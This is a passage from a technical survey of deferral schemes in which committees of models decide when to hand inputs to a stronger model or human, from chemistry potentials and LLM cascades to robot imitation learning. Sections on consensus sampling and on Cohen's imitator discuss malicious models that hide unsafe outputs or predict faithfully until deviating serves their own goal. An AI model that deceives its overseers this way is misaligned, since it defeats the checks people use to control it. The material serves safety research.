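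In the usual procedure, described by Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a committee of three to eight networks predicts the energy or forces for each arrangement of atoms. In the simplest version, the simulation pauses when the disagreement score passes a threshold, the networks train on the result of a DFT calculation, and the simulation resumes. Alternatively, chemists generate many arrangements first and send a batch of the most uncertain ones for calculation. One committee for water needed only 814 reference calculations to describe the liquid, several phases of ice and the surface between water and air. *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020) also used disagreement to steer the simulation, with a penalty that acts as a barrier around regions where the members differ.

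These savings show that disagreement helps to choose training data, but not that it tracks the error of each prediction, which a deferral rule needs. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested this directly with four networks and 3.76 million molecules outside their training data. The rank correlation between the spread of the networks' predictions and the true error was 0.229, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation. They counted a prediction as reliable if its error was below 1.64 kilocalories per mole, which was true of 60 percent of molecules, and flagged the half with the larger spread as unreliable. This classified 57.6 percent of molecules correctly, less than the 60 percent they would have got by calling every prediction reliable.

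The comparison slightly understates the committee's performance, because flagging half the molecules must produce some false alarms when only 40 percent are unreliable. Flagging half at random would have classified 50 percent of the molecules correctly. The published figures imply that deferring the flagged half would catch about 60 percent of the unreliable predictions and reduce their share among the kept molecules from 40 percent to about 32 percent. Those are small gains for running the quantum calculation on half of all inputs.

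Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses the internal state of a single network to predict whether the network's answer is reliable. The classifier was right on 71.6 percent of molecules and added less than 1 percent to the computation. Unlike the committee's score, it had the advantage of learning from molecules whose errors were already known. An operator with labelled inputs could train a similar classifier on a student's internal state.

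*AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025), a workflow for training these potentials automatically, by contrast found a strong correlation between disagreement and true error. Because the raw disagreement score could be too high or too low, it fitted a straight line to convert the score into an error estimate. It also reported, for each threshold, what share of the large errors the score flagged and what share of the flags were correct. Part of the difference from other results may come from the choice of test inputs. A test set that ranges from very familiar to very strange arrangements will produce a stronger correlation than one whose inputs are mostly about equally familiar.

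Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* that the spread of a committee's predictions can level off or even shrink on inputs unlike its training data, while its errors grow. A threshold that works near the training data may therefore fail to defer more distant inputs with some of the worst predictions.

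### Comparing free text

Two models that write a paragraph will almost never choose the same words, so a vote that required exact matches would defer nearly every input. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* compares meanings instead. It scores the similarity of each pair of answers, using methods that range from counting shared runs of words to comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the others. If the highest score is above a threshold, the system returns the answer with that score. Otherwise, it calls the large model.

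Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5. The scores are 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C. With a threshold of 0.6 the system returns B, and with a threshold of 0.8 it defers.

The experiments used committees of three small models and deferred to Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the results when each cascade could use 40 percent of the large model's computation. The alternative cascade uses a single small model and defers when that model gives low probabilities to the words it has written.

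| Task | Semantic agreement | One model's word probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English translation (WMT) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Semantic agreement did better on three of the four tasks, though two of the margins were tiny. The committee for each task was also chosen for its results on that task, so one chosen in advance might do a little worse. On TriviaQA, the answers were only a few words long and most of the small models were weak, so the models often disagreed, whether or not the best of them was right.

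A weak member can still be useful if its answers are never shown to the user. In one translation test, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote every answer that wasn't deferred, and another with 0.5 billion served only as a comparison. Disagreement between the two was a better guide to when to defer than the larger student's own word probabilities.

The method works only as well as its similarity measure. The paper names code as a likely failure case, since two programs can look alike and behave differently. Prose can present the same problem. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" share most of their words, so a measure trained to judge general resemblance may rate them as similar. When a few details matter most, such as a dose, a date or an account number, extracting them and requiring an exact match is safer.

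### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address a harder problem, in which one of the models may be malicious and its bad outputs may look harmless. A program can contain a hidden security hole, for example, that no inspection of the code will find. Their method ignores the text and compares the probabilities that the models assign to it. With two models, of which at least one is safe, it works as follows:

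1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer, *y*.
2. Calculate *p*₁(*y*) and *p*₂(*y*), the probabilities that the two models give to that exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of these numbers divided by their average.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rounds without an accepted answer, abstain. (A deferral scheme would call the teacher at this point.)

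If both models give an answer a probability of 0.02, the method always accepts it. If one gives it 0.02 and the other 0.0002, the acceptance probability is 0.0002/0.0101, or about 2 percent.

The chance of drawing *y* in a given round is the average of the probabilities the two models assign it. Multiplying that average by the acceptance probability gives the smaller of the two probabilities, so a malicious model cannot make an answer more likely in any round than the safe model would. Over *R* rounds, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times that of the safe model. If the safe model would produce an unsafe answer once in a million times, the chance over ten rounds is at most ten in a million. The operator does not need to know which model is safe or what an unsafe answer looks like.

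With more than two models, the operator chooses how many models to trust, *s*, without specifying which ones. The acceptance probability becomes the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of all the probabilities. The risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

The guarantee holds only if at least *s* models are safe on the given prompt. If all the models have the same fault, the method will pass it on. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so small risks add up over many calls. The operator needs the probability of each complete answer, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

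With two models, the method abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *R* is the number of rounds and *Z* is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. For *Z* = 0.2 and ten rounds, this is about 11 percent. A malicious model can make the method always abstain by giving zero probability to every answer the safe model might produce, which reduces *Z* to zero. Kalai and colleagues can limit abstention only when a majority of the models are safe and their answers overlap. For long texts, even two harmless models may have extremely little overlap, because each spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings. The method therefore suits short or tightly specified outputs better than essays.

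In a small test with 30 image prompts, two sources were ordinary runs of the same image model and a third hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a tainted image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tainted images. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and never abstained with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were identical and the tainted source assigned zero probability to any image but its own. With only 30 trials, the 95 percent interval for the rate of tainted images extends up to 12 percent.

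### Agreement-Based Cascading

When the output is a label or a short answer, a much simpler scheme that needs no training may be enough. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) arranges existing models in tiers, from a committee of the cheapest to one or more of the most expensive. Every input starts at the bottom tier. If the models there agree, the system returns their answer. If not, the input goes up a tier, and the top tier answers whatever reaches it.

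The agreement rule has two versions. The voting rule defers an input when the majority answer's share of the vote is at or below a threshold, so three members with a threshold of two-thirds must be unanimous to keep the input. The scoring rule averages the probabilities that the members give to the majority answer, and defers when the average is at or below its own threshold. If three members all choose the same label with probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the voting rule keeps the input, but the scoring rule defers it at any threshold of 0.55 or more.

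Kolawole and colleagues call a deferral rule safe if some threshold θ satisfies

P(agreement score ≥ θ and committee wrong) ≤ ε

for a small ε that the operator chooses. It follows that the whole cascade's error rate exceeds the large model's by at most ε. On deferred inputs the two give identical answers, and the errors on kept inputs come to at most ε of all inputs. Nothing ensures that a safe rule exists for a given committee. If the members often agree on wrong answers, even the strictest threshold will fail.

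The definition counts errors as a share of all inputs, but a user who receives a kept answer will want to know the error rate among kept answers. If ε is 2 percent and the committee keeps half the inputs, up to 4 percent of the kept answers can be wrong. The paper's appendix treats the two rates as equal, so an operator should say which one a target refers to.

The average cost of the two-tier version, as a fraction of the large model's, is

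*k*^(1−ρ) · γ + P(defer),

where *k* is the number of members and γ is the cost of one member relative to the large model. The number ρ runs from 0 if the members run in turn to 1 if they run side by side at no extra cost. (The paper's proposition prints the exponent as ρ, but its cost equation implies 1 − ρ.) Three members that each cost 1/25 as much as the large model, run in turn and defer 20 percent of inputs, cost 3/25 + 0.20, or 32 percent of the full price. Running the members side by side saves time, but an operator who pays for computation still pays for all of them.

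The experiments covered image classification, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. In most cases the cascade was one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single model using the same computation, and it also beat a cascade based on confidence. These comparisons assumed that the extra members added no computation, which the authors call an idealistic case. The bottom tier settled 52 percent of inputs on ImageNet, 73 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93 percent on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative.

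Another experiment ran a cascade of language models through a paid API, at September 2024 prices. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters formed the bottom tier, at $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens. Three with 27 to 72 billion formed the middle tier, at $0.80 to $0.90, and Llama 3.1 405B formed the top tier, at $5.00. On tasks such as arithmetic word problems and questions about a conversation, the cascade matched the accuracy of three more elaborate systems for between 1/25 and 1/2 of their average price. Two of those systems had to train a router for each new task.

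The weakest part of the method is how it sets the threshold. Kolawole and colleagues typically used about 100 labelled inputs and found that larger samples gave similar thresholds, but a stable threshold can still be too loose. If a committee makes no errors on 100 kept inputs, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is still 3 percent, so a sample of that size cannot show that the error rate is within the 1 percent tolerance that the paper also considers.

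### A test for consistent answers

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, offer a rule that has a statistical guarantee and needs no labelled inputs beyond those used in training. They are concerned that retraining a model from a different random start can change the answer a particular person receives. When they trained 24 models on German credit records, the models did not all agree on 57 percent of the test cases.

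Their rule counts the votes for the two most popular answers and computes the probability of a split at least that lopsided if each vote were a coin toss. If the probability is at most 5 percent, the committee returns the more popular answer; otherwise it abstains. A committee of ten returns an answer on a vote of nine to one (2.1 percent) but abstains on eight to two (10.9 percent). A committee of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent.

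For any input, the committee is guaranteed to have at most a 5 percent chance of returning an answer other than the mode, which is the answer the same training procedure would produce most often if repeated indefinitely. Ten-member committees trained from different random starts never contradicted each other on any of the seven datasets. They abstained on 3 to 6 percent of inputs in six datasets and on 29 percent of the German credit cases.

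But the mode can be wrong, as Black and colleagues point out. In their experiments on predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, an ordinary committee of ten was wrong on 31.2 percent of patients. With the test, the committee abstained on 5 percent of patients and was still wrong on about 30.5 percent of the rest. The training procedure makes almost all of these errors consistently, so a test for consistency can't detect them.

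### Setting a threshold on 2,000 labelled inputs

The operator has to measure errors to limit them. Suppose an operator with a committee of five models will accept wrong answers on at most 2 percent of the inputs that are not deferred.

1. Draw 2,000 inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, leaving out any that the students trained on.
2. Find the right answer to each. If the teacher supplies the answers, the result will limit only how often the committee departs from the teacher, and the teacher's own mistakes will not count.
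3. Run the committee on all 2,000 and record each input's vote share and whether the majority answer is wrong.
4. For each possible threshold, count the kept inputs and the errors among them.
5. Calculate a 95 percent upper limit on the error rate, and choose the loosest threshold whose limit is below 2 percent.

The figures below are invented, but the limits are calculated from them with the exact binomial formula.

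| Keep the input if | Inputs kept | Errors kept | Error rate among kept inputs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,400 (70%) | 7 | 0.50% | 0.94% |
| At least four agree | 1,700 (85%) | 22 | 1.29% | 1.84% |
| At least three agree | 1,900 (95%) | 76 | 4.00% | 4.82% |
| Always | 2,000 (100%) | 130 | 6.50% | 7.48% |

The operator should keep inputs on which at least four members agree and defer the other 15 percent. The upper limit of 1.84 percent means that if the true error rate were any higher, a sample of 1,700 kept inputs would contain 22 or fewer errors less than 5 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the operator would have to require unanimity and defer 30 percent.

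Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best can make a scheme look safer than it is. A simple precaution is to start with the strictest threshold, loosen it one step at a time, and stop as soon as the upper limit exceeds the tolerance. The chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the tolerance is then at most 5 percent, however many steps there are.

The seven errors in the top row are all false agreements, so even requiring unanimity could not meet a tolerance of 0.4 percent unless the committee's true error rate were lower than the sample suggests. A finer score might help if the members were less confident on those seven inputs than on other unanimous ones. Otherwise the operator needs different members. Strict tolerances also need larger samples. Even with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of kept inputs, so showing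 that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 kept inputs with no errors.

All of these limits assume that future inputs come from the same source as the 2,000, so they no longer hold under distribution shift. Suppose the operator requires unanimity, and a new kind of document comes to make up a tenth of the kept inputs. If the members agree on a wrong answer for 20 percent of these kept documents, the error rate among all kept inputs rises from 0.50 percent to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45 percent. This is well above the limit of 0.94 percent, but the share of inputs deferred may hardly change. The operator would detect the problem only by continuing to check kept inputs after launch.

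Replacing a member has a similar effect, because an error limit measured with the old members does not apply to the new ones. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* cites as an advantage that such a system keeps working without retraining when a provider updates a model, but the operator should still repeat the test.

### Comparison with one model's confidence

To find out when one model's confidence is a good enough guide, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what an ideal rule would do. It defers an input when

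P(teacher right) − P(student right) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a call, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. Suppose the student has a 60 percent chance of being right on one input and the teacher 62 percent, while on another the chances are 75 and 95 percent. A rule that looks only at the student will defer the 60 percent input first, although the call would gain ten times as much on the other.

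The student's confidence alone is enough to decide which inputs to defer if the teacher is equally likely to be right on every input, because the gain from deferring then depends only on the student's chance of being right. This condition holds when a distilled student is judged only on matching the teacher, since the teacher always matches itself. The student's confidence must still rank inputs correctly by how likely the student is to be right.

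Jitkrittum and colleagues found three situations in which confidence is a poor guide to when to defer. In the first, the larger model was a specialist trained mainly on pictures of dogs, and the confidence rule sent it other pictures that it did poorly on. In the second, some classes had random labels in training, so neither model could do better than chance on them, but the rule kept sending them to the larger model. In the third, most classes had few training examples but were as common as the rest in the test. The larger model did better on these rare classes, which the confidence rule did not take into account. A small network trained on labelled examples to predict when the larger model would help did better than the confidence rule in all three situations, although it could overfit.

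Kolawole and colleagues suggest that agreement is likely to help in such cases because committees are more robust to noise and shift. That may be true of the committee's accuracy, but a disagreement score also comes only from the students, so it contains no information about where the teacher is strong. Students trained on random labels for some classes will probably disagree about those classes, and the scheme will defer those inputs to a teacher that can't answer them either.

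*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compares voting and confidence directly. The study tested five cheap models that choose between fixed verdicts and report a probability for each. The task was to detect whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction of its source. For each of five kinds of error, the researchers combined the three best models in different ways. In majority voting, all three judged every text. In the confidence cascade, the best model judged every text first, and only the texts it was least confident about went to the next model.

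The cascade was more accurate than voting on all five kinds of error. On three of them, it beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points, with an average of 1.1 to 1.3 calls per text instead of three. Voting beat the best single model by about one point on two kinds and did worse on the other three. The researchers chose the cascade's deferral rates on the same texts they used to measure it, but choosing them on separate texts lowered accuracy by no more than 0.52 points.

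Voting worked less well because two weaker models could outvote the best one. This matters less for students that share a training recipe and have similar accuracy. In a deferral scheme, the purpose of a committee is to send split votes to a much stronger model, which the study never did. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against letting unequal models vote on the answer than against using their disagreement as a signal.

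Confidence was not very reliable either. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict, a model's confidence was higher for the correct one only 67 to 73 percent of the time on average. Four of the five models stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on between 10 and 30 percent of their errors, and the fifth did so on 47 percent.

Since neither signal is always better, an operator should compare them on the same labelled inputs and at the same total cost. In the earlier example, running three students and deferring 20 percent of inputs costs 32 percent of the full price. A single student costs 4 percent, which leaves enough to defer 28 percent of inputs. The committee is the better choice only if it lets fewer errors through at 20 percent than the single student does at 28. The operator can also combine the signals, for example by deferring an input if the members disagree or their average confidence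 is low, and test that rule the same way.

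## Deferring in the middle of a sequence of actions

The schemes described so far treat each input separately, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. A student can also be a policy, a model that repeatedly picks an action and observes the result, as in driving a car or folding a shirt. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so one wrong action can lead to states that the training data does not cover.

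Suppose a student errs on one step in 1,000 in familiar states, but a single error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that all its later actions are wrong too. Over a run of 100 steps, it will take 4.9 wrong actions on average, compared with 0.1 if its errors were independent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) cites a more general result by Ross and Bagnell, that errors can grow with the square of the length of the run instead of in proportion to it.

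The threshold test on 2,000 labelled inputs therefore needs three changes. The inputs have to come from runs of the whole scheme, because a teacher acting alone would never reach many of the states that the students reach. The operator also has to test each threshold in its own runs, since a looser threshold lets the students act more often and so leads to different states. Finally, steps in the same run share a history, so 2,000 steps from 20 runs are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate inputs, and it is safer to count how many whole runs succeed or fail.

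Many tasks also have more than one right action. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a teacher may steer 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average and steer straight into the obstacle. Five such networks will have low variance, so the scheme will not call the teacher. If the networks instead learn to pick a side, and three go left while two go right, their variance will be high and the scheme will call the teacher, although any of the five could have driven on safely.

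### EnsembleDAgger

The standard remedy for unfamiliar states is a training method called DAgger. The student acts, the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on the enlarged dataset. This is risky on a real robot, because the student may do something dangerous while it is still learning. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used a committee to decide who acts at each step:

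1. Every network in the committee proposes an action. The student's action is their average, and their variance measures its doubt.
2. The teacher also proposes an action.
3. The student acts if its doubt is at most χ and the squared distance between its action and the teacher's is at most τ. Otherwise, the teacher acts.

Checking the limit on distance requires the teacher's action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, also notes this. Only the limit on doubt can reduce calls to the teacher, so the results for that limit alone are the most useful for deferral.

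Menda and colleagues first tested the two limits separately on a simulated pendulum, with a committee of ten networks. They set the limits so that each let the student act in the same share of possible states. The doubt limit let the student act mainly near states in the training data. The distance limit let it act in scattered regions, some of them dangerous, where its action matched the teacher's by chance.

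In a second test, five networks learned to make a simulated two-legged robot run. The researchers measured how well the student performed alone and how well it performed with the teacher during training. For the same loss in joint performance, the doubt limit produced a better student than the distance limit. Using both limits was the most cautious option. The variance among the networks was a better guide than a direct comparison with the teacher, probably because a match on one action doesn't show that the student can handle the states that follow.

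The method assumes that familiar states are safe, which holds if the teacher keeps well away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where even the teacher must pass close to a failure to reach the goal. The members may have seen many examples there and may agree, yet a small error could still cause a failure. Menda and colleagues also assume that the teacher mostly has one preferred action in each state, which rules out cases like the obstacle. They give no method for choosing χ and τ.

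### Handing control over and back

After the teacher takes over, the scheme needs a rule for when the student may resume. If the same threshold is used for both decisions, control will pass back and forth whenever the score hovers around it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculated how much time this takes when the teacher is a person who has to stop other work and understand the situation each time. If each switch, to the teacher or back, takes as long as *L* actions, ten takeovers of two actions each take 20*L* + 20 units of time, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4*L* + 20. When *L* is 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

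LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict when the student's action will differ too much from the teacher's. LazyDAgger also hands control to the teacher when the classifier predicts this, but returns it only when the actual difference falls below a stricter threshold. It can measure that difference because the teacher is already acting. In three simulated tasks, it switched control 60 percent less often than SafeDAgger on average without making the student worse. A committee can use the same two-threshold rule, with its disagreement score replacing the classifier's prediction.

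*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses bottlenecks by using both a committee's variance and a separate estimate of risk. A network learns to predict the chance that the student will finish the task from its current state, with later success counting for less, and the risk is one minus that prediction. The teacher takes over if either the variance or the risk is high. The student resumes when its action is close to the teacher's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold than the one for takeover.

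They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The last three columns of the table are for runs in which a person could take over. The counts of takeovers and actions include only successful runs.

| What triggers a takeover | Successes without help, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
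| Predicted difference from the teacher (SafeDAgger) | 24 | 17 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold for return (LazyDAgger) | 48 | 11 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| Committee variance only | 49 | 18 | 1.39 | 9.8 |
| Risk only | 49 | 12 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Variance or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 | 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |
| A person watching throughout | 57 | 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |

Adding the risk estimate clearly produced a better student. Its value for deferral after training is less certain, because the difference between 20 successes and 18 is too small to be conclusive, and using variance alone took less than half as many human actions. Each row also has a different student, trained on the takeovers that its own rule triggered, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the student.

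*ThriftyDAgger* also offers a simple way to set thresholds. The operator chooses how often the teacher can step in, such as on 1 percent of steps, and sets each threshold at the value that only 1 percent of the states visited so far exceeded. In the ring task, variance triggered a takeover on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent. This method controls the teacher's workload but does not limit errors, because the student may also fail in states that fall below the thresholds.

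Later systems have kept separate rules for handing control over and handing it back, though several of them replace the committee with another warning signal. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares the current situation with a memory of demonstrations. It uses successful runs left out of training to set one pair of thresholds for when the robot is in control and another for when a human operator is. Control changes only after several successive checks give the same result. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the teacher in control for a short time after each takeover. Both methods prevent rapid switching, but waiting for repeated warnings also delays help. At ten checks a second, waiting for a third warning adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

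The teacher must also be able to start from a half-finished task. In *EqC* (2026), the teacher is an AI agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and takes over when an alarm stops a robot partway through folding a garment. The agent first had to study the original demonstrations, write a control script and practise the full task on the physical robot. At each takeover, it adapted the script to the current state, and its recoveries became training data for the robot's own policy.

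Some agents have no access to their expert until after training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such agents can learn when to give up control. A committee can compute its disagreement score without the expert, but the operator would have no record of takeovers to judge the threshold by.

### An imitator with a guarantee

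The DAgger experiments can start again after a failure. Cohen and colleagues studied tasks with no second attempt, such as dealing with a client by email, where a sales representative can't restart a damaged relationship. Their imitator also decides at each step whether to act or ask the teacher, but it compares probabilities instead of measuring variance. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of candidate models of the teacher, and give each a prior weight. The weights add up to one.
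2. Whenever the teacher acts, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they again add up to one. The result is the posterior.
3. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
4. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it. Take the action with that probability.
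5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use the remaining probability to ask the teacher, who then chooses the action.

For example, suppose four candidates have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second candidate stays because 0.30 is a third of 0.90. The third drops out because 0.08 is only 8 percent of 0.98, and the fourth drops out too. The two that remain might then give these probabilities:

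| | Action A | Action B | Ask the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second candidate | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The imitator takes action A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.2, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If both candidates had given 0.5 to each action, the lowest probabilities for the two actions would have added up to one, and the imitator would not have asked for help. The method can therefore imitate a teacher who passes an obstacle on either side, and the imitator does not ask for help just because the teacher's choice varies.

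The rule is safe because the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than any kept candidate gives it. If the true model of the teacher is among those candidates, the imitator also never exceeds the teacher's real probability. When the imitator asks, the teacher chooses the action, which adds a little to the total probability of each action the teacher might take. In the example, if the first candidate is the true model, the total probability of B is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.24. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the teacher in control. These factors multiply over a long run, so asking has to become rare for safety as well as to save the teacher effort.

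Cohen and colleagues proved five main results. In the formulas, *w* is the true model's prior weight.

- The probability of asking falls towards zero. The expected sum of its cubes over all time is at most (number of actions) × (24/*w* + 12)/α³. The total number of questions may still be unlimited.
- The true model stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*.
- As long as it does, the probabilities with which the imitator chooses its own actions approach the teacher's.
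- The gap between the course of events under the imitator and under the teacher grows no faster than the number of steps to the power of two-thirds, so the average gap per step shrinks. (The measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)
- An event that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in control remains unlikely with the imitator.

The last two results also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The protection against unlikely events is numerically weak. When an event is extremely rare, squaring its probability under the teacher (say, from one in a billion to one in a billion billion) lowers the upper limit on its probability under the imitator only about eightfold.

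To illustrate the method, they simulated a travel agency with three demanding clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the teacher chooses yes or no for each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models. A client quits if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the client's own.

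In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the teacher an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client quit. A client needed a restaurant in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of requests. After 1,000 steps in one simulation, the kept candidates gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest.

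The experiment set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If the candidates start with equal weights, the second result limits the chance that the true model ever drops out to about five in a billion. But the first result limits the sum of cubed probabilities only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and that sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The theorem therefore proves that asking eventually becomes rare, but doesn't explain why it became rare so quickly in the experiment. The experiment also doesn't test whether the method works with an incomplete list of candidates, because its list included the true model by design.

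### How many questions the guarantee takes

The paper names two main weaknesses. The true model must be on the list, but a computer model of a person will never be exact. The choice of α also depends on a prior weight that nobody knows. Discussing the method, Koen Holtman gave an example with 10 billion equally weighted candidates. An α of 10⁻⁴ keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true model is almost certainly left out. Keeping all of them requires an α of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, which makes the limit on asking far looser.

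That discussion followed Michael Cohen's 2021 AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented an early version of the paper. The post was about harmful candidates, models that predict the teacher correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some goal of their own. A search through a large enough set of models might find some.

Paul Christiano asked how many questions an imitator would need to ask to be safe from harmful candidates. In his example there are *N* equally weighted candidates, only one of which is correct, and *N* decisions. On one unknown decision, all the harmful candidates recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct candidate disagrees. On every other decision, a different harmful candidate disagrees and the rest recommend the right action. The imitator can't determine whether the one that disagrees is the correct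 candidate, so it has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate only one candidate.

The number of questions thus grows in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the truth. With a million candidates, the imitator might need a million questions, whereas it would need about 20 if each question halved the list. Christiano thought the prior probability of a correct model of a person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of questions impossibly large.

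Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than this in the worst case, and that the limit he had proved was worse. But he expected most wrong candidates to fail early and in large groups. If the imitator's first observation was a paragraph of text, at least half of the leading wrong models would have predicted something else. The only wrong candidates to survive this phase would be those that could predict correctly but chose not to. The number of questions would then depend on the weight of these candidates relative to the truth.

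Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turned a similar idea into an algorithm. It assumes there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each candidate predicts one of them with certainty at every step. The harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. At each step, the algorithm adds up the weight of the surviving candidates that predict each action. If all of them agree, or if one action leads by more than ε, it acts without asking the teacher. Otherwise, it asks the teacher and removes every candidate that was wrong.

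If ε is 0.01 and the totals are 0.52 for action 0 and 0.48 for action 1, the algorithm chooses 0. Removing all the harmful candidates would leave action 0 with at least 0.51, so the harmless candidates would also have chosen 0. That choice may still be a mistake, but Kosoy assumes that mistakes by harmless candidates are not dangerous. If the totals were 0.503 and 0.497, the algorithm would ask.

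The algorithm asks only when the totals are close, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight until that weight is near ε, which takes about log(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one candidate with a weight of δ or more, which takes up to about ε/δ further questions. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.0001, the total is roughly 7 + 100. The algorithm helps only if harmful candidates are rare to begin with. In Christiano's example, they hold nearly all the weight, so ε/δ is *N* − 1 and the algorithm does no better than before.

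Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for teachers who always act the same way in the same situation. For teachers who vary, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)², because a harmful candidate could then shift its probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. He also had three other worries.

Christiano's most basic objection was that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. In a model that takes a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the intended version needed 100 bits more than a harmful one. Cohen thought the harmful version would be longer, because it has to predict what the teacher would do and also decide when to deviate. The part that predicts the teacher should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had a proof,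 and the case for asking only a manageable number of questions depends on who is right.

Christiano also pointed out that running many candidates multiplies the computation needed for each decision. Cohen has argued that finding good candidates takes most of the computation, so keeping the runners-up adds little. That may be true of a method that compares candidates explicitly, but ordinary neural network training produces one model, with no runners-up to keep. The added computation matters less for a small committee of students that each need little of it than for copies of the most capable model available, though no operator could run 2¹⁰⁰ of either.

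His third worry was that every system using such a rule might stop and ask at the same moment. Kosoy's answer was to begin with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world safely, instead of trillions of robots that all need supervision. Operators of much smaller fleets face the same problem. If each of 1,000 robots needs help 1 percent of the time, about ten teachers will usually be enough. But if a power cut confuses all the robots at once, they would need 1,000 teachers, so each robot needs a safe way to wait for help.

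### When a bad model can choose the moment

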